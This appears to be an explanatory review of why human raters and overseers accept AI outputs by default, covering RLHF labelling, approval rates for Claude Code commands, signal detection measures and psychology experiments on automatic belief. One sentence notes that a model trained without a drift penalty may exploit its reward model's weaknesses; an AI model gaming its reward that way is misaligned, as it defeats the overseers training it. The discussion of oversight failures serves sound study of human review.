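# Default acceptance of AI outputs and what it implies for human raters and overseers

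## What it means to accept an AI's output by default

Default acceptance means treating a claim as correct unless something prompts doubt. People do this with train timetables, colleagues' remarks, and the text, code and advice they get from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is usually harmless and saves time, but it becomes a problem when someone's job is to catch the system's mistakes.

A rater scores a model's outputs or chooses between them, and developers use those judgements to train or test models. An overseer can approve, correct or stop what an AI system decides or does. If a rater misses an error, it may shape how a later model answers everyone who uses it. Errors that an overseer misses take effect immediately, and the system might delete a database, for example.

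### A rater and an overseer at work

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the method in its title with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on chatbot answers. A rater compared two models' answers to the question of who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is wise to check a recent source, since political positions change. The rater rightly preferred GPT-4's answer, but the record would look the same whether the rater knew the president's name, looked it up, or just liked the longer and more careful reply.

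Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses choices like this one to train a language model. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions fairly well. The model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. This choice is recorded as a preference label. From many such labels, a second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score that predicts which outputs raters prefer. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model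 may come to exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) recounts that researchers used the method in 2017 to train agents for Atari games and robots, and extended it to large language models with InstructGPT in 2022. Training can also use signals other than human labels, and OpenAI describes training ChatGPT with reward signals "from a variety of sources". But the basic method has no step that compares an output with the facts. The reward model learns what raters favour, and how closely those preferences follow the truth depends on how well the raters judge it.

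A programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, is one example of an overseer. In manual mode, the tool needs the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the tool presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time.

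Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment with no project of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, but they knew somebody was evaluating them. Even with a generous allowance for the setting, 13.6% is very low.

### Four explanations for the same click

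A tester who approves a dangerous command and a rater who marks a false answer as correct have both accepted an output, whatever their reasons. There are at least four explanations for why people do this. They tend to be grouped together under words like "trust" or "gullibility", even though they call for different remedies.

The most radical is automatic belief, in which understanding a claim already includes believing it. Psychologists call this the Spinozan account, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, and contrast it with the Cartesian account, after René Descartes, on which a person can understand a claim without believing it and then accept or reject it by the same kind of assessment. *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (Peters, 2017) criticises the Spinozan account but sets out its modern form clearly. It holds that people at first believe every proposition they entertain,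 that different mental systems handle accepting and rejecting, and that only rejecting takes effort. A distracted person can therefore still acquire beliefs but struggles to get rid of them. Much of the account's support comes from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which distracted people tended to remember false statements as true. If the account is right, a rater who reads "Jacob Zuma" believes for a moment that Zuma is president, and needs extra effort to stop believing it.

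Default acceptance can also take the weaker form of a presumption of truthfulness. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people are able to doubt what others tell them, but they ordinarily assume others are honest and don't consider that a statement might be false until something prompts them to, such as a motive to lie or a clash with known facts. This presumption about people may not carry over to software. But the software talks like a person, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-like conversation affects how competent and trustworthy a model seems.

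In informed guessing, a person has no firm opinion but must answer anyway. If most claims in the setting are true, "true" is the better bet, and the person can choose it without believing the claim. Peters cites an experiment by Street and Kingstone in which people judged whether speakers in short videos had told the truth. People who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" leaned towards "truth", but those who could also answer "unsure" did not.

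Rating jobs differ in whether raters can skip prompts they aren't qualified to judge. Contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could at one time skip a prompt far outside their expertise. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, new instructions told them to stop skipping such prompts, rate the parts they understood, and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The note records the rater's uncertainty but the score does not, so anyone who sees only the score will miss it.

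Finally, a person may decide not to check. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research that treats reliance as a choice, which depends on how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, how likely they are to do better alone, and what is at stake. Choosing not to check can be reasonable. Suppose that one output in twenty is wrong, and that a check takes five minutes and always finds the error. Finding each error then takes 100 minutes of checking on average. That is worth doing to catch a wrong drug dose, but not a bad restaurant suggestion.

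The explanations come apart when something about the task changes:

| Why the person accepts | More time | An "unsure" button | A reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic belief | More false claims rejected, since rejection takes effort | Little change: the person already believes the claim | Does not prevent the initial belief, but may prompt a later correction |
| Presumption of truthfulness | Little change: nothing has raised the question | Little change: the person does not feel unsure | Large change: this is where doubt begins |
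| Informed guessing | Helps only if the time brings new evidence | Large change: guesses of "true" become "unsure" | Fewer guesses of "true", for correct outputs as well as wrong ones |
| Decision not to check | More checks, unless the person has a better use for the time | Depends on whether "unsure" costs less than a check | More checks, because each is likelier to find something |

The button is the best way to tell automatic belief from informed guessing. A warning in advance separates automatic belief from a presumption of truthfulness because, as Peters points out, on the Spinozan account people should tend to accept a statement even after being told it is false. Extra time is a poor test because, although it should help under automatic belief, it also makes checking easier, and a rater paid by the task may spend the extra minutes on the next one.

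Real behaviour seldom fits one row. Claude Code's users approve 97% of commands but only 61% of plans. That gap would be odd if understanding a proposal were enough to make people accept it. However, plans give users more to disagree with on taste, and a user may reject one without finding an error, so the contrast is suggestive but not conclusive.

Some bad labels have nothing to do with acceptance. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors rate ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI on projects that can include more than ten thousand people. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. A reward model receives those labels in the same form as careful ones.

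### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who misses errors may be bad at spotting them, or may spot them well enough and hesitate to object. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology with roots in radar engineering, gives each possibility its own number. Treat a wrong output as the signal. A hit is a wrong output that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of error the reviewer needs before flagging anything:

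d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 flags wrong and right outputs equally often, which is no better than chance. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs rather than flagging them.

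Suppose that two people each review 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. One is strict and the other lenient.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 10) | 6 | 3 |
| Correct outputs flagged (of 90) | 9 | 2 |
| z(hits) | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.28 | −2.01 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| c | 0.51 | 1.27 |

The strict reviewer catches twice as many errors as the lenient one, though both are nearly equally able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The lenient reviewer needs more evidence before objecting, so training in how to recognise errors would not address the difference. If the lenient reviewer objected on less evidence, they would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

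It is also not clear that the lenient reviewer should change. The strict reviewer makes 13 mistakes (4 misses and 9 false alarms) and the lenient one makes 9 (7 misses and 2 false alarms). Accepting all 100 outputs unread would result in 10 mistakes, fewer than the strict reviewer makes. The strict reviewer does better than the lenient one only if a missed error is more than about two and a third times as bad as a false alarm. This is surely true when the error is a dangerous command, but probably not when it is awkward phrasing.

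People don't always accept information by default either. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) showed 274 Americans 80 political headlines, half of them true. The participants judged only 46% of the true headlines to be true, and 28% of the false ones. The study treats truth as the signal. Treating errors as the signal instead leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, which gives an average c of −0.38, a lean towards doubt. The researchers note that people generally have a low threshold for accepting information because most of what they meet is true. Political headlines are evidently an exception, at least when an experiment asks people whether they are true.

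Calculating either d′ or c requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's testers had a hit rate of 13.6%, but that figure alone cannot show whether they failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and clicked anyway. If they refused harmless commands 3% of the time, which is how often ordinary users refuse requests of all kinds, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, meaning they were both poor at spotting danger and very reluctant to object. Small samples can produce rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. Hubeny and colleagues replace a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases, so a reviewer who flags none of 10 errors gets a hit rate of 5%.

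### Acceptance is not overreliance

A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is at fault. If 95% of a model's outputs are right, a reviewer who accepts 95% may have flagged every error and nothing else. Another reviewer with the same acceptance rate might flag 5% at random and catch, on average, one error in every 400 outputs. The same caution applies to follow rates, the share of cases in which people who consult an AI adopt its answer. It also applies to the 97%, since Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The planted command is much better evidence of a problem.

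Expectations can also shift during the work. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain some of that fall, but someone who has seen 50 harmless requests also has a reason to expect the next one to be harmless. It is then sensible to raise the criterion for refusing, as long as a plainly dangerous command would still meet it.

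Overreliance, a narrower term than acceptance, means adopting an AI's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing over a decision that a person should have kept. They treat overreliance as behaviour, which separates it from trust. Somebody may distrust a system and still follow it to save time. Underreliance is the opposite failure, ignoring the system when it is right. The strict reviewer overrelied on 4 outputs and underrelied on 9, while the lenient one overrelied on 7 and underrelied on 2. The strict reviewer's other 81 acceptances and the lenient reviewer's other 88 were correct.

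Default acceptance means accepting an AI's output without checking it, whether or not the output is correct. It differs from overreliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong. A person can study a wrong answer for ten minutes and still be persuaded by it, and advice to look harder will do little for that person. The literature sometimes conflates the two. When Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for overreliance, they looked for cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. These criteria describe how a person reached a decision, not whether the output was wrong. The difference hardly matters among incident reports, because few people report an unchecked answer that turned out fine. It matters a good deal in a rating job or an approval queue, where counting cases of overreliance requires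 knowing which outputs were wrong.

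## The evidence that understanding a claim means believing it

If people automatically believe what they read, the belief may last only an instant, which makes it hard to detect. By the time a rater gives a score, they may have rejected the answer and forgotten that they accepted it.

### Two ways to run a library

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared the mind to a library of a few million books, very few of them fiction, whose librarian wants to tell fiction from nonfiction at a glance. The librarian could put a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction. A new book would then have no tag until somebody had read it, so anyone could see that it was unread. The librarian could instead tag only the fiction. This is much less work, but a new novel without a tag looks the same as nonfiction.

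On the Cartesian account the mind uses red and blue tags, and on the Spinozan account it tags only the fiction:

| Step | Cartesian account | Spinozan account |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the claim | Stores it with no truth value | Stores it as true |
| Finding that it is true | Adds a "true" tag | Changes nothing |
| Finding that it is false | Adds a "false" tag | Adds a "false" tag |
| Interruption before tagging | The claim has no truth value | The claim still counts as true |

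Both procedures give the same answers when nothing interrupts them, so asking people what they believe cannot show which one they use. But suppose somebody adds a novel to the shelf and keeps the librarian from reading it. The librarian with two colours will say they don't know what kind of book it is, while the librarian who tags only fiction will say it is nonfiction. On the Spinozan account, people who are interrupted while processing claims should therefore mistake false claims for true ones but make no extra mistakes about true claims. On the Cartesian account, interruption should impair judgments of true and false claims equally.

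Psychologists of language had already used a similar idea. As Gilbert and colleagues point out, Clark and Chase proposed in the early 1970s that people start with a "truth index" set to true and change it only if a sentence turns out to be false. This explained why people verify true sentences faster than false ones.

### Invented words and a tone

In their first study, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 female students at the University of Texas that they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", each for eight seconds. The words were actually invented, so the students had no prior knowledge to judge the statements by. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared for three seconds, though on some trials neither did. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the word appeared, and the student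 had to press a button as fast as possible.

The students then answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" They could choose "true", "false", "no information" (they had seen the statement but never learned whether it was true) or "never seen". The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the published figures from 100%:

| Answer | False claim, no tone | False claim, tone | True claim, no tone | True claim, tone |
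|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55% | 35% | 55% | 58% |
| Opposite ("true" for "false" or the reverse) | 21% | 33% | 22% | 17% |
| Neither "true" nor "false" | 24% | 32% | 23% | 25% |

The tone reduced correct answers about false claims by 20 percentage points and barely changed those about true claims, as the Spinozan account predicts. If interruption affected both kinds of claim alike, a difference this large would turn up about 3% of the time (p = 0.028). However, the error central to the theory, remembering a false claim as true, rose from 21% to 33%, but the increase missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.067). The students also reacted to the tone more slowly after "false" than after "true" (577 against 537 milliseconds), as expected if rejecting a claim takes extra work, though that result was borderline too (p = 0.058).

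These percentages come from few answers. Gilbert and colleagues dropped two students who had missed a tone, and each of the other 33 saw only two false claims with a tone. That makes 66 answers, so the 20-point fall amounts to about 13 of them. About 12 of the 20 points went to "true", and the other 8 went to responses that committed the student to neither truth nor falsehood. Students would have no reason to give those responses if they believed every claim at first and then marked only the false ones.

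The result is hard to interpret. In a signal detection analysis of the group averages, with "false" as the response to detect, d′, which measures how well students told false claims from true ones, falls from about 0.9 without the interrupting tone to 0.6 with it. Meanwhile c, which measures their reluctance to answer "false", rises from about 0.3 to 0.7. Lost tags would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of answering "true" when unsure.

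Gilbert and colleagues saw this problem and gave two arguments against guessing as the explanation. If the tone had made the students forget the interrupted statements, they should have mistaken more of these than of the others for statements they had never seen, but the rates were 9% and 8%. When the test included new statements, the students called 8% of them false and only 3% true, so they had no general habit of calling unfamiliar statements true.

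A student might still have remembered the statement but forgotten whether it was labeled true or false. Gilbert and colleagues reasoned that uncertain students would hesitate, but they found no extra hesitation. Students who wrongly called a false claim true took 3.4 seconds on average when a tone had interrupted them, compared with 4.0 seconds when it had not.

The argument from new statements works well against complete forgetting but less well against forgetting only the verdict. The unfamiliarity of a new statement is a reason to call it false, but a half-remembered statement feels familiar. The timing argument is weaker still, because a student who reasons "I recognise this and don't remember the word 'false', so it's probably true" can answer quickly without having believed the claim earlier. Such a student also had no button for a forgotten verdict, since "no information" was for statements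 that had come without one.

### A warning in advance, and reading without judging

If people accept claims because they presume others are truthful, warning them that a claim is false should stop them from accepting it. Gilbert and colleagues tested this by showing 20 women videos of smiling men. Either just before or just after each face, the women learned whether the man's happiness was "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone followed, and they had to say whether it was high or low. With the tone, correct identification of false smiles fell from 65% to 35%, while correct identification of true smiles went from 60% to 65%. Knowing in advance that a smile was false did not detectably protect the women from this effect.

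This is the boldest result in the paper, since it suggests that people cannot choose to take in a claim as false, but it rests on very little data. Gilbert and colleagues analysed 18 of the women, and each saw only one false smile with both an advance warning and a tone, so a warning could have helped a good deal without being detected. The women also had to answer "true" or "false". Street and Richardson (2015) argue in *Descartes Versus Spinoza* that this restriction compromises the evidence for a bias towards truth.

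The third study had no interruptions. Thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, such as that it has white fur. They then saw true and false statements about glarks and were told either to judge each statement or just to read it as fast as possible. The same statement appeared again about ten seconds later. Students judged 83.1% of false statements correctly when they had not read them quickly beforehand, but only 75.5% when they had. For true statements, a quick first reading raised accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%.

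Reading a claim without judging it made students more likely to call it true later, even though they had learned the facts minutes before. This may be closer to a rater's work than a task with tones, because a rater may skim a long answer before going back to score it. But repetition makes statements feel familiar, and familiar statements tend to seem true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Gilbert and colleagues reply that a first exposure helped when students had to judge the statement, so exposure alone cannot explain the errors. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a student who has already judged a statement can remember the answer and give it again.

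### From memory to prison sentences

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, tested whether people would act on false information they had failed to reject. Participants read two crime reports as the text moved across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false details made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to watch a line of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years for each criminal.

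Without the digit search, participants recommended sentences of about 7 years when the false details made the crime seem worse and 6 when they excused it. With the search, they recommended about 11 years and just under 6, so the gap grew from about one year to more than five. The false details also changed how dangerous and likeable the distracted participants found the criminal, and whether they thought counselling would help. In another experiment, participants read false information about a college student and then judged how much they liked the student. Time pressure had the same kind of effect on these judgments as the digit search had on the recommended sentences.

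These decisions are better evidence that default acceptance can do harm than a memory test is, but they may not show that belief is automatic. Participants who were too busy to notice that a detail was red had some reason to use it, since most of the report was true. The comparison between true and false statements was also flawed, because the digit search distracted participants only while they read the false ones. The experiment therefore could not show whether the same distraction would have impaired memory for true statements.

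Many people who think about AI learned of these experiments from *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a short essay on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written widely about the dangers of advanced AI, presented the Cartesian account as the one that seems obvious and Gilbert's as the surprising alternative. One commenter concluded that people shouldn't multitask when they need to evaluate what they are looking at. Hugo Mercier disagreed in the comments and cited a paper that he thought refuted the strongest of Gilbert's ideas.

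The commenter's advice is sensible, but it goes a step beyond the experiments. Gilbert's researchers told participants which claims were false, then tested whether they retained that information. A rater usually has to find the error first. If people have trouble remembering a correction they were given, finding an error unaided is presumably harder, but these experiments did not measure that.

### The same bias without distraction

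On the Spinozan account, undistracted people should be much better than distracted people at rejecting false claims. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) tested this in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, using French versions of the crime reports. In their first experiment, 74 students listened to recordings in which one speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones, and the students knew which speaker to disbelieve. Half of them also had to count forms of the verb *avoir* ("to have") during both true and false statements, which removed the flaw in the earlier comparison.

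False details affected both groups' judgements of the criminals. The gap between the harsher and the milder judgements was 0.48 standard deviations with the counting task and 0.57 without it. Counting made memory worse for every kind of statement, but it did not specifically make students more likely to remember false statements as true. Students in both groups more often remembered false statements as true than true statements as false.

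A second experiment, with 43 students, went back to text on a screen and a search for the digit 5. The false details again affected both groups, and the digit search did not significantly change the size of the effect. This result is not decisive, because the distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials and may have largely ignored the task, although they did remember fewer statements than the others. Groups of about 20 can also be too small to detect a modest effect of load. They should be large enough to detect one the size of the 1993 effect on prison terms, since Pantazi and colleagues calculated that 12 participants would be enough for that.

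The original reports contained more true statements than false ones, which could have taught participants to answer "true". The researchers then used equal numbers of each, and the bias remained even without distraction. Students still judged the criminal more severely when the false details made the crime worse (5.7 against 4.7 on an 11-point scale). The way the statements were presented mattered much more. When students read them one at a time, each with its own label, they no longer mistook false statements for true ones more often than true ones for false.

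Pantazi and colleagues conclude that the bias probably arises after people have understood and stored a claim, when the content becomes separated from its label in memory. In a story, a false detail becomes connected to the other details, and its label is easy to lose. This undermines automatic belief as an explanation, but it makes default acceptance look more serious. Students who knew which statements were false were still influenced by them even with nothing else to do, so the absence of distractions was not enough to protect them.

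*Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) also used connected stories about everyday events, such as friends having dinner. Each story had 40 test sentences, 30 in a colour that meant "true" and 10 in a colour that meant "false". Some participants saw colours that were easy to tell apart, and others saw similar colours. In the first study, 198 participants recognised fewer of the sentences marked false than of those marked true, so the labels influenced what they took in.

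A second study tested how well 248 people remembered the labels. The odds of remembering a false sentence as true were 3.7 times the odds of remembering a true one as false. People who remembered a false sentence as true were about as confident as people who answered correctly, which is what one would expect if they believed the sentence. Similar colours made people forget more sentences of both kinds, as the Cartesian account would suggest. But they did not make people remember more false sentences as true, even though they should have made it harder to attach a "false" tag. Antes and colleagues conclude that neither account fully explains the results.

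They also acknowledge that their measure mixes memory with guessing, and the design makes this a serious problem. Three quarters of the sentences were true, so someone who had forgotten a sentence's colour could answer "true" and usually be correct. The confidence ratings don't reliably separate memory from guessing. The scale ran from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("I am certain"), and a participant who had noticed how many sentences were true could honestly report 75% confidence without remembering the colour.

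### Belief without endorsement

*Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2014) defends a stronger form of the Spinozan account than Gilbert's against the objection that anyone can think "dogs are made of paper" and be sure that they don't believe it. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum reads Gilbert as leaving open whether people accept claims out of a habit they could drop. In his own view, they have no choice, because the mind is built so that entertaining a claim is enough to believe it.

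Mandelbaum answers the objection by separating acceptance, which is automatic and unconscious, from endorsement, which is a conscious judgement about what it is reasonable to think. He counts the state that acceptance produces as a belief because it can cause behaviour and serve as a premise in reasoning. He argues that when people introspect and report their beliefs, they are reporting what they endorse. On his view, someone who considers the claim about paper dogs forms a weak belief that it is true, quickly rejects it, forms a much stronger belief that it is false, and notices only the second. A rater who reads that Jacob Zuma is president of South Africa, knows this is false and marks the answer wrong would likewise hold two contradictory beliefs for a time.

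Mandelbaum illustrates the distinction with Fred, a thin man who thinks he sees a beer belly whenever he looks down. When his friends assure him that he has none, he sincerely agrees. Yet he keeps checking himself in mirrors, buys baggy shirts and hesitates over fried chicken. Mandelbaum says that Fred believes he has a beer belly but endorses the opposite. He reads the prison-term experiment similarly. Distracted participants used the false details to draw conclusions about prison sentences, danger and counselling, so the details did more than stay in memory.

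Mandelbaum cites an experiment by Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff to show that acceptance is more than a habit. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. Even those who had learned beforehand that the scores would be bogus rated their own ability in line with them. Mandelbaum argues that people can usually drop a rule of thumb once they know it doesn't apply, so if acceptance were only a habit, these participants should have disregarded the scores.

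Information can affect a judgement without anyone believing it, at least in the ordinary sense. Pantazi and colleagues describe experiments by Fiedler and others in which participants were asked whether a person was aggressive. They said no, but later rated the person as more aggressive. Mandelbaum could count this as belief, since the idea of aggression influenced what people went on to think. A critic could say that the question merely brought aggression to mind. The disagreement is partly about how much influence a thought must have to count as a belief.

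The paper that Mercier recommended, by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, is a more direct challenge. They found that distraction made people remember false statements as true only when knowing the statement was false was uninformative, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast". It had no such effect when the falsehood was informative, as with "this person owns a television". Mandelbaum replies that a person without a television is surprising, so participants thought about it for longer and remembered it better, and that the result is therefore not evidence about belief. That may be right, but it is an awkward reply for a defender of Gilbert's experiments, because differences in memory might also explain the results with the invented Hopi words.

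The claim that everyone believes every thought for an instant is very hard to refute with behavioural evidence. Mandelbaum suggests that people who consider the claim that all dogs carry deadly viruses would probably sweat slightly if they then met a dog, which a laboratory could test. If nobody sweated, however, a defender could say that the belief was too weak or that a stronger, opposite belief had overridden it. Mandelbaum himself allows that absurd beliefs seldom affect behaviour and that stronger beliefs usually prevail over weaker ones. If people did sweat, a critic could reply that imagining a danger is enough to cause fear.

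Other parts of the theory are easier to falsify. Mandelbaum predicts that brain damage can destroy the ability to reject claims while leaving acceptance intact, but never the reverse. A patient who fully understood claims but could not believe any of them would be strong evidence against the theory. The theory also implies that mental load should interfere with rejecting claims but not with accepting them, and the results of Pantazi and colleagues count against this.

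A later restatement of the theory makes that test less clear. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, describe rejection as a separate system with limited capacity, which people mostly use when they expect a challenge to what they already think. They add that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject information quickly. This fits everyday experience better than the idea that people find every falsehood hard to reject. But it also means that a study may find no effect of load just because its participants were sceptical, so the theory's proponents need to specify in advance when people will reject claims quickly. For raters, this matters more than whether they believed a false claim for an instant, because a belief they reject before giving a score need not affect the score.

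## The evidence that people guess "true" when unsure

If the tone in Gilbert's Hopi experiment made students forget more of the verdicts, they may have been undecided and guessed only because the answer options forced them to. The result therefore need not be evidence of automatic belief.

Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, call informed guessing the "informed Cartesian account". It predicts that the bias will change with the setting. Police officers, for example, tend to judge suspects' statements as lies, which makes sense if they expect suspects to lie. The Spinozan account predicts that everyone starts by believing, whatever they expect.

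### Gilbert's method with a third button

Street and Kingstone recruited 82 students and adapted Gilbert's smiling-faces experiment. The students watched 20 silent eight-second clips of people talking about someone they had supposedly met on holiday. After each clip, the word "Lie" or "Truth" appeared for three seconds. On eight of the clips, a tone interrupted the students, as in Gilbert's Hopi experiment. Later they saw a still picture of each speaker and had to recall which word had followed the clip, but they did not have to detect any lies.

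For 42 students the only answers were "lie" and "truth". Another 39 could also answer "unsure". The table gives "truth" answers as a share of all "truth" and "lie" answers:

| Answers on offer | No tone | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| "Lie" or "truth" | 47% | 56% |
| "Lie", "truth" or "unsure" | 48% | 51% |

With two buttons, the tone raised the share of "truth" answers by nine percentage points (p = 0.011), much as Gilbert would have expected. With three buttons, the rise was three points and could easily be chance (p = 0.404). The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.019), which matters more than one being significant and the other not. Street and Kingstone calculated that the three-button results were about 11 times as likely if the tone had no effect as if it had one. A standard two-sided calculation from their published t value gives a ratio closer to 4, which is moderate evidence that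 the tone had no effect.

The main worry about the design is that Street and Kingstone removed the "unsure" answers, about 10% of responses, before calculating these shares. They had a good reason, since otherwise 50% would not mean "no bias" in both groups. But the result then depends on which answers the "unsure" button replaced. Suppose the two-button group gave 100 answers after a tone, 56 of them "truth". If ten of those 56 had been "unsure" instead, 46 of the remaining 90 answers would be "truth", or 51%, which matches the three-button group. If the ten came equally from "truth" and "lie", the share would be 57% and the bias would remain. Informed guessing predicts that they come from "truth", and Street and Kingstone report that the button reduced "truth" answers but not "lie" answers.

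A defender of the Spinozan account can reply that a button press records only what people consciously think, so someone might press "unsure" while unconsciously believing the speaker. Street and Kingstone answer that this objection would also rule out Gilbert's evidence, which came from the same kind of button press. They also used the same distraction as Gilbert, who chose it because it was supposed to expose the automatic stage. This defends their experiment well against Gilbert's, but less well against Mandelbaum, who separates unconscious acceptance from conscious endorsement and has other arguments for unconscious acceptance. The experiment removes one piece of support for his view without showing that unconscious acceptance doesn't happen.

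An anonymous reviewer suggested another defence, that the Spinozan account might hold for written claims but not for judgements about people. The clips were silent, so the students had no claim to understand and then believe. Street and Kingstone reply that Gilbert applied the theory to smiles, lie detection and prison sentences, and that a theory about how the mind is built should not depend on the task. That is a fair answer to Gilbert, but raters mostly read text, and the silent clips did not test whether people believe written claims by default.

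Street (2013) had already tested an "unsure" button with text in the doctoral thesis *Lie Detection*, and the results were messier. Seventy-nine people learned Gilbert's invented Hopi words, and some could later answer "unsure". Interruption raised the share of "true" answers only among people without that option, as informed guessing predicts. But people with the option still favoured "true", which made up roughly 60% to 70% of their answers other than "unsure", with or without an interruption. People were also especially likely to say they had never seen a statement if it was false and a tone had interrupted it. Street concluded that forgetting might explain the results better than either account.

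### The first seconds, and the last word

If belief comes first and doubt later, the bias should be strongest at the start of a judgement. Street and Richardson tested this by having people judge a speaker continuously instead of once at the end. Street describes one such experiment in which 45 people watched videos, this time with sound, and held down a key throughout to show whether they believed the speaker. Those with only two keys favoured "truth" from early on, while those who also had an "unsure" key showed no significant bias. They used the "unsure" key 38% of the time in the first fifth of a video and 17% in the last.

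This fits an initial period of indecision, but the evidence about the first moments is limited. The average video lasted 33 seconds, so its first fifth lasted more than six seconds. When Street looked at the first ten seconds in two-second steps, only 20 of the 45 people had given enough early responses to be included. "Truth" made up 60% of verdicts in the two-key group and 37% in the other, a borderline difference (p = 0.052). "Unsure" is also the natural answer at the start on any theory, because the speaker has said very little that anyone could believe.

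The opposite happened when people gave one verdict after hearing a whole statement. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Are You Hiding Something From Me?*, had 79 students judge speakers from the same set of videos:

| Verdict | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 54% | 50% |
| Lie | 46% | 33% |
| Unsure | – | 17% |

Here the students mostly chose "unsure" in place of "lie". With the "unsure" verdicts removed, "truth" rose to about 60% of the rest, so the students looked more trusting than with only two options. Street and Richardson offer two explanations. Students who could answer "unsure" may have suspected a lie but hesitated to accuse anyone. Alternatively, students with only two options may have taken their own uncertainty as a sign of lying, and so guessed "lie".

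In the second explanation, people still make an informed guess, but their information favours "lie". This makes the theory harder to test, because an undecided person might reasonably guess either way, so the theory needs to specify in advance which information people will use. Street and Richardson suggest that people rely most on general expectations when they have little to go on, and that being unsure becomes informative once they have heard everything. This is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

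### Separating memory from guessing

Adding a button changes the task. The psychologists Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder instead use the full pattern of people's answers to estimate how much they guess. Their model, a multinomial processing tree, treats each answer as the end of a sequence of steps, each with its own probability. In their experiments, people read statements labelled "true", "false" or "uncertain". Later they see these statements again, mixed with new ones, and decide whether each is old and, if so, how it was labelled.

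Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), in *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, set out the steps for an old statement as follows:

1. The person recognises the statement with probability D.
2. If they recognise it, they remember its label with probability d and answer correctly.
3. If they recognise it but have forgotten the label, they guess. The probability of guessing "true" is a.
4. If they don't recognise it, they guess that it is old with probability b, and then guess that its label was "true" with probability g. Otherwise they call it new.

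Adding up the routes that end in the answer "true" gives:

P("true" for a statement labelled true) = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

P("true" for a statement labelled false) = D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

D and d can take different values for each label. The second formula has no Dd term because someone who remembers the label "false" will not answer "true". New statements and those labelled "uncertain" help to estimate how often people guess "true". These statements never had a "true" label, so in this model anyone who calls them "true" must be guessing. A computer then finds the values that best fit the number of answers of each kind.

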